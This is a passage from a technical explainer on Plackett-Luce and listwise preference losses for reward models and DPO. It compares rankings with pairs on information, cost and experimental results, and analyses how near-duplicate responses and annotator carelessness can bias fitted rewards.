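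Khetan and Oh recover consistency by keeping fewer pairs. They look for separators, items that have a known relation to every other item and at least one item below them. They then compare each separator with every item below it, weighting all the comparisons equally. One of their examples has six items, a to f, and 13 known pairwise relations. Only a and e are separators, so the method keeps the five comparisons of a with the others and the comparison of e with f, and discards the other seven. When only the worst response is known, there are no separators, so learning from that report requires the full sum.

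### Convexity and finite scores

The three losses are convex in the scores. Each is a sum of terms of the form "logarithm of a sum of exponentials, minus a score", where the first part is convex and the second is linear. So if every response has its own free score, gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. This guarantee doesn't hold for a neural network, because its scores are not linear in its weights.

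A convex loss can still lack a minimum at finite scores. The classical condition for a finite minimum in Bradley-Terry also applies to full rankings. It requires that, however the responses are split into two groups, each group has a response that ranks above one from the other group at least once. A single ranking always fails, because its top response never loses. The rankings ABC and BAC together also fail, because C is always last and its score falls without limit. ABC and BCA together meet the condition, and the fitted scores are unique up to an added constant.

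The condition is stricter for top-choice data, where a response can beat another only by being chosen as the best. The score of any response that nobody has put first falls without limit. Most reward-model datasets have one ranking per prompt, so none of the three losses would reach a minimum at finite scores if each response had its own score. As with single pairs, shared weights and short training keep the scores finite.

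A similar lack of uniqueness appears when a loss acts directly on a policy. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy on comparisons of short segments of behaviour. Its loss is convex but not strictly convex, so many policies can fit a finite dataset equally well. Some of these policies put a high probability on actions that never appear in the data.

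### The Plackett-Luce form of DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) extends to rankings with the substitution that produced its pairwise loss. Write h(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] for the part of the reward that depends on the response. The reward is then

r(y) = h(y) + β log Z,

where Z depends on the prompt alone. Taking exponentials gives exp(r(y)) = exp(h(y)) · Z^β. The factor for place k in the Plackett-Luce probability becomes

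exp(h(yₖ)) · Z^β / ( [exp(h(yₖ)) + … + exp(h(y_K))] · Z^β ).

Z^β appears once in the numerator and multiplies the whole denominator, so it cancels. This happens separately in every factor, and what remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the policy and the reference model:

loss = Σₖ ( log[exp(h(yₖ)) + … + exp(h(y_K))] − h(yₖ) ), for k from 1 to K − 1.

Rafailov and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix. It is the full Plackett-Luce loss with h in place of the reward model's score, and with two responses it becomes the usual DPO loss. Z cancels only if all the responses answer the same prompt, because otherwise the denominator would contain different values of Z.

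The parameter β determines how far the policy has to move from the reference model to fit a given set of worths. If β is 0.1 and A's worth is three times C's, the policy must raise A's probability relative to C's by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, compared with the reference model.

de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, arrive at the pairwise loss from another direction. They treat reinforcement learning as inference about which trajectories in a batch are better, and recover DPO by applying Plackett-Luce to a batch of two.

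### Rankings do not give an absolute scale

Training on rankings, like training on pairs, leaves the level of the scores arbitrary with any of the three losses. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for Plackett-Luce. Two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same ranking probabilities, because the difference cancels in each factor, just as Z^β does.

A ranking of nine answers provides evidence about eight independent gaps between scores, compared with one for a single pair. But all nine answers are to the same prompt, so the ranking can't put answers to different prompts on a common scale or show whether any of the nine is good enough to use.

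InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings of up to nine responses, which did not determine a zero point for its scores. Before reinforcement learning, the developers shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

Learning an absolute reward level requires a different kind of data. *Foundations of Large Language Models* describes pointwise training, in which an expert rates a single output, for example on a five-point scale. These ratings are comparable across prompts if raters use the scale consistently.

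### Three uses from 2026

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) uses Plackett-Luce to fit a reward that people can read and edit. The researchers turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, such as whether a response overstates its certainty. A language model scored candidate responses on these items and also ranked the responses. The reward is a weighted sum of the item scores, and the researchers estimated the weights from the rankings.

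Because this reward is linear in its weights, the Plackett-Luce loss is convex in the weights as well as in the scores. If every response to a prompt has the same score on an item, that item adds the same constant to all their rewards. The constant cancels in the loss, so the prompt provides no information about that item's weight. Gaebler and colleagues kept the 89 items that either varied meaningfully in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust by hand. They then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt under the new reward, and fine-tuned the model on those candidates. Raising the weight on conservative argumentation and lowering the weight on liberal argumentation made responses to political questions more conservative, including on topics left out of the training data.

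Blume and colleagues apply the full Plackett-Luce form of DPO to models that describe videos. They build a chain of captions by starting with an accurate one and having a language model add one error at a time. Each caption keeps all the errors of the one before it, so the correct order is known without asking people for rankings. Training on whole chains gave slightly better captions than pairwise DPO on the top two captions in each chain. However, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had found training on pairs more stable in most of its tasks.

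This procedure has no random annotator, and an accurate caption always ranks above its corrupted copy, so the worths don't describe anyone's choice probabilities. If the scores were unconstrained, the gaps between them would grow forever. Plackett-Luce is used here because it separates the captions' scores in the right order. Blume and colleagues stopped training after 1,000 steps in most runs and added a small next-token prediction loss to keep the model's ability to generate text from collapsing.

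The top-choice loss suits data with one good response and several bad ones that are not ranked against each other. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) construct such data for instructions with many requirements. They generate the good response from the full instruction and the bad ones from altered instructions that omit or reverse some of the subjective requirements, such as an encouraging tone. A response that ignores the tone and one that ignores the intended audience are both failures, but the procedure does not establish which is worse, so they use a DPO loss with a single softmax over the good response and all the bad ones. For requirements that a program can check, such as valid formatting, they use a separate stage of reinforcement learning, with the share of requirements met as the reward.

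## Do full rankings teach a reward model more than pairs?

The claim that rankings teach a reward model more than pairs can mean three things, and each needs its own test. First, one ranking may contain more information than one comparison. Researchers can test this by giving both methods the same number of labels. Second, a ranking may take less time or money to collect than the comparisons that would provide the same information. Researchers can test this by holding the annotators' time or the labelling budget fixed. Third, a reward model may learn more from a set of rankings with the full Plackett-Luce loss than with the all-pairs loss. Researchers can test this by keeping the rankings the same and changing only the loss.

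### How many comparisons does one ranking replace?

If annotators follow Plackett-Luce, we can compare rankings with pairs using Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a parameter. With plenty of data, its inverse is the variance of the best available estimate. When responses are equally good, choosing one from m options gives 1 − 1/m units of information, summed over all their scores, so a comparison of two gives 1/2. Ranking three responses means choosing the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two, which gives 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6, as much as 2.33 separate comparisons.

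The table extends this calculation to longer rankings and to the other two losses. Each entry is the number of independent comparisons, spread evenly over the same responses, needed to estimate the score gaps as precisely as one ranking does.

| Responses ranked | Pairs implied | Full Plackett-Luce loss | All-pairs loss | Top-choice loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
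| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

A ranking of nine responses provides as much information as about 12 separate comparisons, a third of the 36 pairs it implies, because the information in those pairs overlaps. Most of the gain comes from collecting rankings rather than from the choice of loss function. Switching from a loss over all pairs to the full Plackett-Luce loss raises the equivalent number of comparisons by 14% for nine responses and by less than 4% for three. These figures change when some responses are much better than others, because a nearly certain outcome reveals little about the size of the gap.

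### Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's analysis

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied the same two losses for a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. A developer would have such a reward after freezing the network and training only its last layer. They assume that annotators rank K responses to each prompt and that the rankings follow Plackett-Luce with the true weights.

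Both estimates converge on the true weights, with an error that shrinks like √(d/n) as the number of rankings n grows. In this error measure, errors count more in directions of feature space where the compared responses differed more, and don't count at all in directions where they never differed.

The bound for the full loss contains an extra factor that grows like K², which the all-pairs bound lacks. This factor makes the guarantee for rankings of nine about 20 times weaker than the one for pairs. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to a loose proof, and their comparison of variances supports them. With enough data, the full Plackett-Luce estimate has the smaller variance because it accounts for the dependence among the pairs. In simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full loss also had the smaller error as the data grew, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine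 than for rankings of four.

Even if the weights converge, the resulting policy can still be poor. Suppose one unusual response appears in a single comparison and happens to win. The fit may give it a very high score, and a greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest predicted reward, will choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the greedy policy falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from.

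Their remedy, pessimism, is to build a confidence set around the fitted weights, containing every weight vector that is plausible given the data, and pick the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set. This lowers the estimated value of responses unlike those in the data. In the four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards, so the method measures each response against a reference point. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

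Nobody can build this confidence set exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference model as a practical substitute. Longer rankings don't remove the need for that penalty, because the four-action failure also occurs with them. Poor coverage can therefore harm a policy trained on the scores far more than the choice between the two losses can.

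### When longer lists provably help

The bound with the K² factor gets worse as annotators supply more information. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) point out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that two later analyses of ranking feedback have the same problem. In each round, their online algorithm, M-AUPO, shows the annotator the set of responses with the highest average uncertainty under the current estimate, then learns from the annotator's ranking.

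If every set has K responses, the policy's shortfall after T rounds is at most of order d/√(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Replacing pairs with lists of eight responses halves the bound, as would collecting four times as many pairs. Lee and colleagues believe this is the first result for ranking feedback in which efficiency explicitly improves with set size. The gain depends on choosing informative sets, so it is not guaranteed for a fixed dataset in which most responses are uninformative.

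All these theoretical gains assume that annotators' rankings follow Plackett-Luce. If they don't, the full loss and the all-pairs loss generally converge on different scores, and both may be wrong. The variance comparison then shows only which estimate converges faster, not which one ends up closer to what people want.

### A test with a vision-language model as the annotator

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports an experiment that can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the loss. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, ranked pictures of the scene by how close they were to the goal. A reward model learned from these labels, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the arm on the reward model's scores.

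Katkuri and colleagues compared four ways of using the annotator model. In two of them, the annotator ranked three, four or five images. One trained on these rankings with the full Plackett-Luce loss and the other with the all-pairs loss. In the third, the annotator chose between two images. The fourth, an existing method called RL-VLM-F, also used pairs but called the annotator twice for each pair, once to describe the images and once to choose between them.

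After 18 warm-up rounds without labels, every method received four labels in each of 182 training rounds. This came to about 728 calls per run, or 1,456 for RL-VLM-F. The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds and tested each final policy on 20 attempts. The table gives average success rates, and its last column averages the three tasks.

| Method | Drawer | Door | Button | All three |
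| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plackett-Luce, 3 images | 74% | 40% | 22% | 45% |
| Plackett-Luce, 4 images | 86% | 48% | 41% | 58% |
| Plackett-Luce, 5 images | 81% | 54% | 26% | 54% |
| All pairs, 3 images | 83% | 44% | 36% | 54% |
| All pairs, 4 images | 84% | 52% | 45% | 60% |
| All pairs, 5 images | 89% | 47% | 7% | 48% |
| Single pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% | 55% |
| RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% | 53% |

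The full Plackett-Luce loss beat the all-pairs loss in three of the nine matched comparisons and lost in the other six. Only one difference was significant before correction for the number of tests, the 26% against 7% for pressing the button with lists of five (p = 0.045). The corrected p-value was 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues take this difference as a sign that keeping the full ranking can help when lists are longer, but a single uncorrected result out of nine is weak evidence.

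More surprisingly, policies trained on single pairs did about as well on average as those trained on the same number of rankings. A ranking of five implies ten comparisons, and the calculation for equally good responses suggests it should replace about five single pairs. The experiment is too noisy to rule out a benefit from rankings, with standard errors of 13 to 22 percentage points on the door task. According to the paper's abstract, at least one list length matches or beats the other methods in every environment, but that comparison gives Plackett-Luce three chances and each pairwise method only one. Even so, Plackett-Luce trailed both pairwise methods on the drawer task.

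A smaller experiment on the drawer task gave the learner one ranking of three images per round instead of four. Success fell to 49% with Plackett-Luce and 55% with all pairs, and individual Plackett-Luce runs ranged from 0% to 85%. Choosing images from different stages of the task raised Plackett-Luce's success rate from 27% to 93% on three seeds. Those seeds included the two worst of the original five, so the improvement is probably exaggerated, but it is much larger than any difference between the losses. It also fits M-AUPO's reliance on well-chosen sets. Katkuri and colleagues add that, in a comparison by Lee and colleagues, a rank-broken method ran faster and performed better than a Plackett-Luce method given the same rankings.

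### Tests on language models

Developers have trained language models on full rankings for some years. In 2023, Preference Ranking Optimization applied a Plackett-Luce style of loss directly to a policy, and later that year the Starling-7B team trained the chat model's reward model on GPT-4's rankings of seven responses. Much academic work still reduces lists to pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) observes that many studies score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest and lowest, which exaggerates reward gaps under Plackett-Luce.

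Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, compared the pairwise and Plackett-Luce forms of direct preference optimization (DPO) on the same rankings. They had instruction-tuned models of different strengths write five responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored the responses to produce a ranking. They trained base models on 1,675 of these rankings, using the same number of optimisation steps for each form of DPO. On new prompts, they then ordered five responses by the trained model's average log-probability per token and compared this order with the reward model's. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the two orders, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

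| Base model | Before training | Pairwise DPO | Plackett-Luce DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −0.043 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.453 |

Plackett-Luce did better each time, by at most 0.014. The differences for the smallest and largest models are several times their standard errors over five seeds, so they are probably real. The difference for the middle model is about one standard error. The variance calculation predicts small, fairly consistent gains like these for lists of five, although it can't be checked closely against a correlation.

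Other changes to the loss had larger effects. Haldar and colleagues also propose losses that raise the scores of higher-ranked responses and lower those of lower-ranked ones without assigning a probability to the ranking. Their better variant on each model beat Plackett-Luce DPO by 0.03 to 0.11. They also had GPT-4.1 mini compare answers from four trained models with answers from the same models before training. Plackett-Luce DPO won 49% to 69% of these comparisons, the lowest rate of the four ranking methods on every model. One of the new losses won 55% to 95%. All the methods used the same learning rate and β, and tuning them separately for each method might have narrowed the gap.

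The same paper found that correlation and the rate of picking the best response both improved as training lists grew longer. This is evidence that longer lists provide more information per label, but each longer list also required more responses and scores.

### What does a ranking cost?

Whether rankings save money depends on how much of annotators' time goes to reading and how much to judging. If nine equally good responses follow Plackett-Luce, one ranking replaces about 12 separate comparisons. An annotator who judged those pairs one at a time would read about 25 responses, against nine for the ranking. But sorting nine responses two at a time can take 19 or more comparisons, since each one at best halves the 362,880 possible orders. Rankings therefore save reading but may require more judging, so they are most attractive for long answers whose differences are easy to see.

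Human memory also limits how many options people can rank at once. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to short lists and cite advice by Saaty and Ozdemir to ask people about no more than seven options at a time, while InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine. The calculation also leaves out an advantage of separate pairs. They can come from 12 different prompts, which helps because a reward model has to work on prompts it has never seen.

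None of the experiments above measured how much effort these comparisons take people. Zhu and colleagues simulated their rankings, Haldar and colleagues took theirs from a reward model, and Katkuri and colleagues took theirs from GPT-5.6 Luna. A reward model scores each response separately, so ranking five responses takes only five scores. A vision-language model can judge either a list or a pair in one call, but a list contains more images. Over 728 calls, lists of five require 3,640 images and pairs require 1,456. In the robotics experiment, the runs with the fewest calls used one ranking of three images per round. They made 182 calls, and the robot opened the drawer 49% of the time, compared with 89% for single pairs with 728 calls.

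### Errors in the lower ranks

So far a longer ranking has been at worst a small help. It can do harm if annotators place the best response carefully and hurry over the others. Suppose A, B and C have worths of 3, 2 and 1, and annotators choose the best of the three as Plackett-Luce predicts but put the remaining two in random order. With unlimited rankings, the fitted worths would be:

| Loss | A | B | C |
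| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Plackett-Luce | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1 |
| All pairs | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Top choice | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The full loss preserves the order but shrinks the score gap between A and C from 1.10 to 0.58. It does worst because it treats the choice between the last two as if it were made as carefully as the first. The top-choice loss ignores the careless choice and recovers the true worths, but it also discards information. With nine equally good responses, the first choice contains only about a seventh of the information in the full ranking. A developer who trusts the first three places can compromise by keeping the first three factors of the Plackett-Luce probability.

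Haldar and colleagues' experiment can't show how much this matters in practice, because they removed the hard cases. Of 3,854 complete rankings, 444 contained an exact tie in the reward model's scores. They kept only the 2,279 in which each response scored at least 0.5 above the next. Human rankings of similar answers would be less clear-cut.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, change the loss instead of the data. They list several reasons to distrust an observed ranking, including inconsistent annotators, near-ties and errors by a reward model that produced the labels. Their loss allows an imaginary adversary to replace the label with another ranking of the same responses, with a total probability of at most ρ. The adversary does most damage by putting all of ρ on the single ranking with the highest loss, so

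robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss of the observed ranking + ρ × loss of the worst-case ranking.

Both terms use the full Plackett-Luce loss. The worst case is the ranking that sorts the responses from lowest score to highest, so finding it doesn't require checking every possible order. The loss of a ranking is the sum of the logarithms of its denominators minus the sum of the scores, and the sum of the scores is the same for every order. Each denominator adds up the worths of the responses not yet chosen. Taking the low-worth responses first keeps the high-worth ones in as many denominators as possible, which makes every denominator as large as it can be.

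If A, B and C have worths of 3, 2 and 1 and the observed ranking is ABC, the ordinary loss is 1.10. The worst-case ranking is CBA, which has a probability of 1/15 and a loss of 2.71. If ρ is 0.1, the robust loss is 0.9 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 2.71 = 1.26.

The correction penalises large gaps, because they make the reversed ranking very unlikely and its loss very high. With a single pair and ρ at 0.1, the robust loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20, the same gap that Bradley-Terry gives when nine of ten annotators agree. With a single ranking of three, the robust loss is lowest when A is about 1.6 above B and B is about 2.3 above C. Under the ordinary loss, these gaps would grow without limit.

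Wu and colleagues prove that the robust loss remains convex when the lists are fixed and the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, up to a normalising term. In their experiments, the robust loss largely preserved performance when the labels were clean and helped most when the researchers had severely corrupted the top of the ranking. It also made larger lists more reliable when a policy generated its own lists and a reward model ranked them.

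The method is a crude correction for carelessness in the lower ranks. An annotator who can't separate the eighth response from the ninth will sometimes swap them, but will rarely reverse the whole list. The adversary incurs the same penalty for either change, and always chooses the reversal. The correction therefore also reduces the gaps at the top, where the annotator may have been careful. Dropping the lower factors avoids this, provided the developer knows which ranks are unreliable.

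## What goes wrong when some responses are near copies of others?

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu reviewed the book in which Luce had set out his choice axiom, and objected that the axiom mishandles options that are almost the same. In his example, a listener picks a recording of a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony three times in five. The listener picks Debussy just as often over a second recording of the symphony under another conductor, and has no preference between the two Beethoven recordings. Offered all three, the listener should still pick Debussy about three times in five. Under Luce's rule, Debussy has a worth of 3 and each Beethoven recording a worth of 2. Adding the second Beethoven recording therefore lowers Debussy's chance from 3/5 to 3/7, and the listener becomes more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy.

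*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a version with text. The options are three messages, "dog", "cat" and "feline", each a guess at a person's favourite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each win half the time when they are the only options. Adding "feline", another word for "cat", gives dog lovers no reason to switch, so "dog" plausibly keeps its half and the two words for cats get a quarter each. Luce's rule with equal worths instead gives each message a third. In the plausible case, "feline" takes choices only from "cat", whereas independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires it to take them from both existing options in proportion.

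### Do real choices violate IIA?

Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016), in *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, ran statistical tests of IIA on a variety of datasets and reported how often it fails. Tomkins's slides, *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice*, based partly on joint work with Benson and Kumar, present several tests that count violations, using data on restaurant advertisements, musical taste and transport. These are consumer choices, which are quite different from an annotator's comparison of long answers.

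Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested the effect of near copies by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle in the middle of a grid. Of 40 participants who could take one good path on the left or an equally long one on the right, 19 went left (47.5%). Another 37 participants saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. If the three right-hand paths are equally good, Luce's rule predicts that 23% of this group will go left, but 15 did (41%).

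Bobu and colleagues' test rejects the 23% prediction with a p-value of about 0.01, but it treats the first group's 47.5% as exact. By a rough calculation, allowing for sampling error in that group too raises the p-value to about 0.08. The result is in the direction Debreu expected, but the study is small.

Checking for one suspected violation doesn't take much data. If "dog" wins half the time against "cat" and still wins half the time when "feline" is added, about 65 choices from the set of three would usually be enough to reject the one third that Luce's rule predicts. A test that must catch any violation needs far more. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, proved that the number of observations must grow at least as fast as the square root of the combined size of all the sets under test. Ten options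 form 1,013 sets of two or more, and the square root of their combined size is about 71. For 20 options it is about 3,200, and for 30 about 127,000. If the test covers only pairs, the square root is slightly less than the number of options. These figures show only how fast the requirement grows, and the actual sample size also depends on how small a violation the test has to detect.

Fitting separate probabilities to every set of responses and testing whether they fit better than Luce's rule rejects IIA far too often, even when IIA holds. A developer would learn more from testing for the violations most likely to matter, and those caused by near copies are obvious candidates.

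### How a majority can lose

Xu and colleagues show how near copies affect a reward model. Suppose 60% of people like two nearly identical responses, A1 and A2, and the other 40% like a third response, B. People who like the A responses pick between them at random. When offered all three, people choose A1 30% of the time, A2 30% and B 40%.

Minimizing the top-choice loss gives scores whose softmax matches these shares. B's worth is therefore 4/3 of A1's, and its score is higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If the same people compare A1 with B alone, 60% choose A1, so A1's score is higher by ln(3/2), or 0.41. The order of the scores reverses even though people's preferences are the same. More data from sets of three would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct the order, because the model is misspecified.

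In practice a language model usually writes the responses, so the mix varies from set to set. Xu and colleagues analyse this case for two categories of response. A share p of people prefer category A and the rest prefer B, and nobody has a preference within a category. The base model writes each response independently, and each falls in category A with probability q. The reward model learns one score per category.

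If the two scores start out equal, the softmax predicts that A will win in proportion to its share of the responses in the set. When people choose A less often than that, training lowers A's score. Sets from a single category provide no information about the gap, so only mixed sets count. For sets of m responses, with m at least 3, A ends up with the lower score if

p < (q − qᵐ) / (1 − qᵐ − (1 − q)ᵐ).

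The right-hand side is the average share of A responses in mixed sets. If the base model produces category A 80% of the time, it takes these values:

| Responses per set | Support that A needs |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 9 | 77% |

With pairs, A needs only a simple majority, because a mixed pair always has one response of each kind. With sets of three, 60% support for A is exactly the threshold, so the two categories get equal scores. With sets of four, 60% isn't enough, and B's worth is about 1.35 times A's.

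The threshold rises with q, so a base model that already writes mostly what people like is more likely to produce a reward model that penalises those responses. If q were 50%, A would need only 50% support at any set size. The rising threshold could become a problem for developers who collect new choices from each improved version of a model, because every improvement adds more copies of the popular answer. But the threshold can't exceed 1 − 1/m, so with sets of four, the reward model won't penalise a category that more than 75% of people like, whatever the base model does.

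Xu and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, the trained policy's probability of producing category A goes to zero as the dataset grows. The result covers both reinforcement learning on a reward model and direct preference optimization (DPO). This extreme outcome depends partly on their training objective, which multiplies the reward by the number of training examples, so that with enough data the KL penalty hardly matters. With a fixed β and a reference model that produces category A 80% of the time, the KL-regularised policy would produce A this often:

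| Training data for the reward model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 86% | 99.6% |
| Sets of four | 75% | 17% |

At β = 1 the mistake costs a few percentage points. At β = 0.1 the policy mostly writes what the minority wants.

### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues also trained real reward models, built on the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer, and GPT-4 a longer one with some background. There were two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query had one answer from each model in the first set, and one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers in the second.

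The researchers used GPT-4 in place of annotators and told it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, whether the set had two answers or four. The researchers then tested the reward models on 1,000 new pairs with one answer from each source. The model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. The model trained on sets of four did so less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

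This reversal is expected when near copies split the wins. In a set of four, the lone concise answer wins 30% of the time, and the three informative answers split the other 70%, about 23% each. The top-choice loss therefore gives the concise answer about 1.29 times the worth of each informative one. Accuracy of 70% is close to the best that any fixed order of the two sources could achieve, because the simulated annotators prefer the concise answer in the other 30% of cases.

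The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a neural network trained in the usual way, but not how common it is. The researchers report similar results for other prompts without giving the figures. They also fixed the mix at one to three, the most uneven split possible in a mixed set of four. With that mix, the order reverses whenever support for the majority type falls below 75%. If 80% of the simulated annotators had wanted an informative answer, the GPT-4 answers would have kept the higher score. Human annotators may also have stronger preferences among three informative answers than a language model instructed only to look for information. Such preferences would concentrate the votes and weaken the effect.

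Still, people do sometimes choose from more than two responses. Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest several replies to a human agent who is helping a customer. The agent sends one, and the developer can use that choice as training data. When a language model writes four suggestions for the same customer, some will often be nearly the same.

### Does training on pairs avoid the problem?

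Most reward models learn from pairs of responses, where A1 and A2 can't split the vote against B because all three never appear in the same set. Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is not pronounced in the common approach of fitting a reward model to pairs and then optimising a policy against it.

This protection depends on how people gave their judgements, which the format of the training data can hide. Xu and colleagues suggest that turning a choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices might be more robust, but warn that this could have other flaws. The conversion doesn't help if annotators named only a winner. In the example with A1, A2 and B, "B beats A1" is recorded in 40% of cases and "A1 beats B" in 30%, so fitting Bradley-Terry gives the same wrong gap.

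Full rankings do help. Suppose the majority rank both A responses above B, the minority rank B first, and everyone orders A1 and A2 at random. The fitted worths are then:

| Feedback | Loss | Worth of B, with A1 and A2 at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner only | Top choice | 1.33 |
| Winner only | Winner paired with each loser | 1.33 |
| Full ranking | Full Plackett-Luce | 0.50 |
| Full ranking | All pairs | 0.67 |
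| Separate pairs | Bradley-Terry | 0.67 |

After someone in the majority has picked A1, they pick A2 over B, and this second choice corrects the order. But the full Plackett-Luce loss overcorrects, putting the odds of A over B at 2 to 1 when people choose A over B 3 to 2. With three copies of A, the worth of B drops further, from 0.5 to about 0.41 times that of A. The all-pairs loss recovers the pairwise odds exactly. The top-choice loss is the only one of the three that gets the order wrong here, though it is the safest when annotators rush the lower places in a ranking.

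Near copies also waste labels in pairwise comparisons, though they don't bias the scores. If a base model produces category A 80% of the time and category B otherwise, 68% of random pairs contain two responses from the same category. Annotators are indifferent between those responses, so their labels give no information about whether they prefer A or B.

Near copies can cause some training methods to fail even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning is meant to make a policy produce each kind of response as often as people prefer it, and it scores each response by the policy's own log-probability for it. Suppose category A has ten possible wordings, all equally likely, and 60% of people prefer it to category B. Fitting the pairs makes each wording of A 1.5 times as likely as each wording of B, but a category's total probability also depends on how many wordings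 it has. If B also has ten, the policy produces A 60% of the time, as intended. If B has 100, the policy produces A only 13% of the time, and if B has 1,000, only 1.5%.

Xu and colleagues prove that inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration both fail in this way as the number of wordings of B grows. Sequence likelihood calibration pushes the log-probability of the chosen response above that of the rejected one by a margin. Xu and colleagues expect these failures to cause a bias towards long answers, since a long answer can be reworded in many more ways than a short one. That is plausible, but they don't test it.

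DPO doesn't have this problem when it learns from pairs. It scores a response by how far the policy's probability for it has moved from the reference model's. If an idea has 100 wordings, the reference model has already divided the idea's probability among them. Training multiplies the odds between two ideas by a factor that depends on the preference and β, not on the number of wordings.

### Copies in a pairwise dataset

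Near copies can also affect an ordinary reward model trained on pairs, because they change how often each kind of comparison appears in the data. This does no harm if a single Bradley-Terry model describes all the annotators, because the true scores fit every comparison and repeating some comparisons doesn't change the fit. If annotators have different tastes, usually no set of scores fits every comparison. The fitted scores are then a compromise, and extra copies give some comparisons more weight in it.

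Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, construct a case with three responses, a, b and c, and three groups of annotators. Each annotator follows Bradley-Terry with worths of 100, 10 and 1 for their favourite, middle and least favourite response:

| Share of annotators | Favourite | Middle | Least favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | a | b | c |
| 30% | c | a | b |
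| 30% | b | c | a |

Across the whole population, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle. When every pair appears equally often, the fitted scores have the same order as the average win rates, so a gets the highest score.

Now add an exact copy of c. Response b usually beats c, so it gains another opponent it can beat. Response a usually loses to c, so it gains another opponent that beats it. The table gives the fitted scores relative to b, with no penalty on large scores:

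| Response | Original three | With a copy of c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.12 | −0.23 |

Adding the copy provides no new information about anyone's preferences, but it changes which response wins. The reward gaps are small because the three groups' preferences largely cancel out, but a weak KL penalty would magnify them. With β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the KL-regularised policy would produce response a 3.3 times as often as response b before the copy is added, and 0.37 times as often afterwards.

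This failure differs from the one in the Oppenheimer experiment. Here, no annotator sees c and its copy alongside a third response, and each annotator follows Bradley-Terry exactly. The failure requires a mixed population of annotators and an uneven dataset, and both are likely in real preference data.

### Giving copies less weight

Procaccia and colleagues adapt their remedy from voting theory, where a rule is independent of clones if adding a near-identical candidate can't change which kind of candidate wins. Their requirement for a reward model is stronger, because adding a near copy of a response should barely change any of the scores.

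Exact copies are easy to handle, because a developer can merge their data before training. Near copies are harder. Any cut-off for merging creates a jump, where a tiny change in wording decides whether two responses count as one or two. Procaccia and colleagues instead give each response a weight and multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both responses:

weighted loss = −Σ w(x) · w(y) · P(x beats y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)).

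Here w is a weight, not a worth, and P(x beats y) is the observed win rate. A small added penalty keeps the scores finite.

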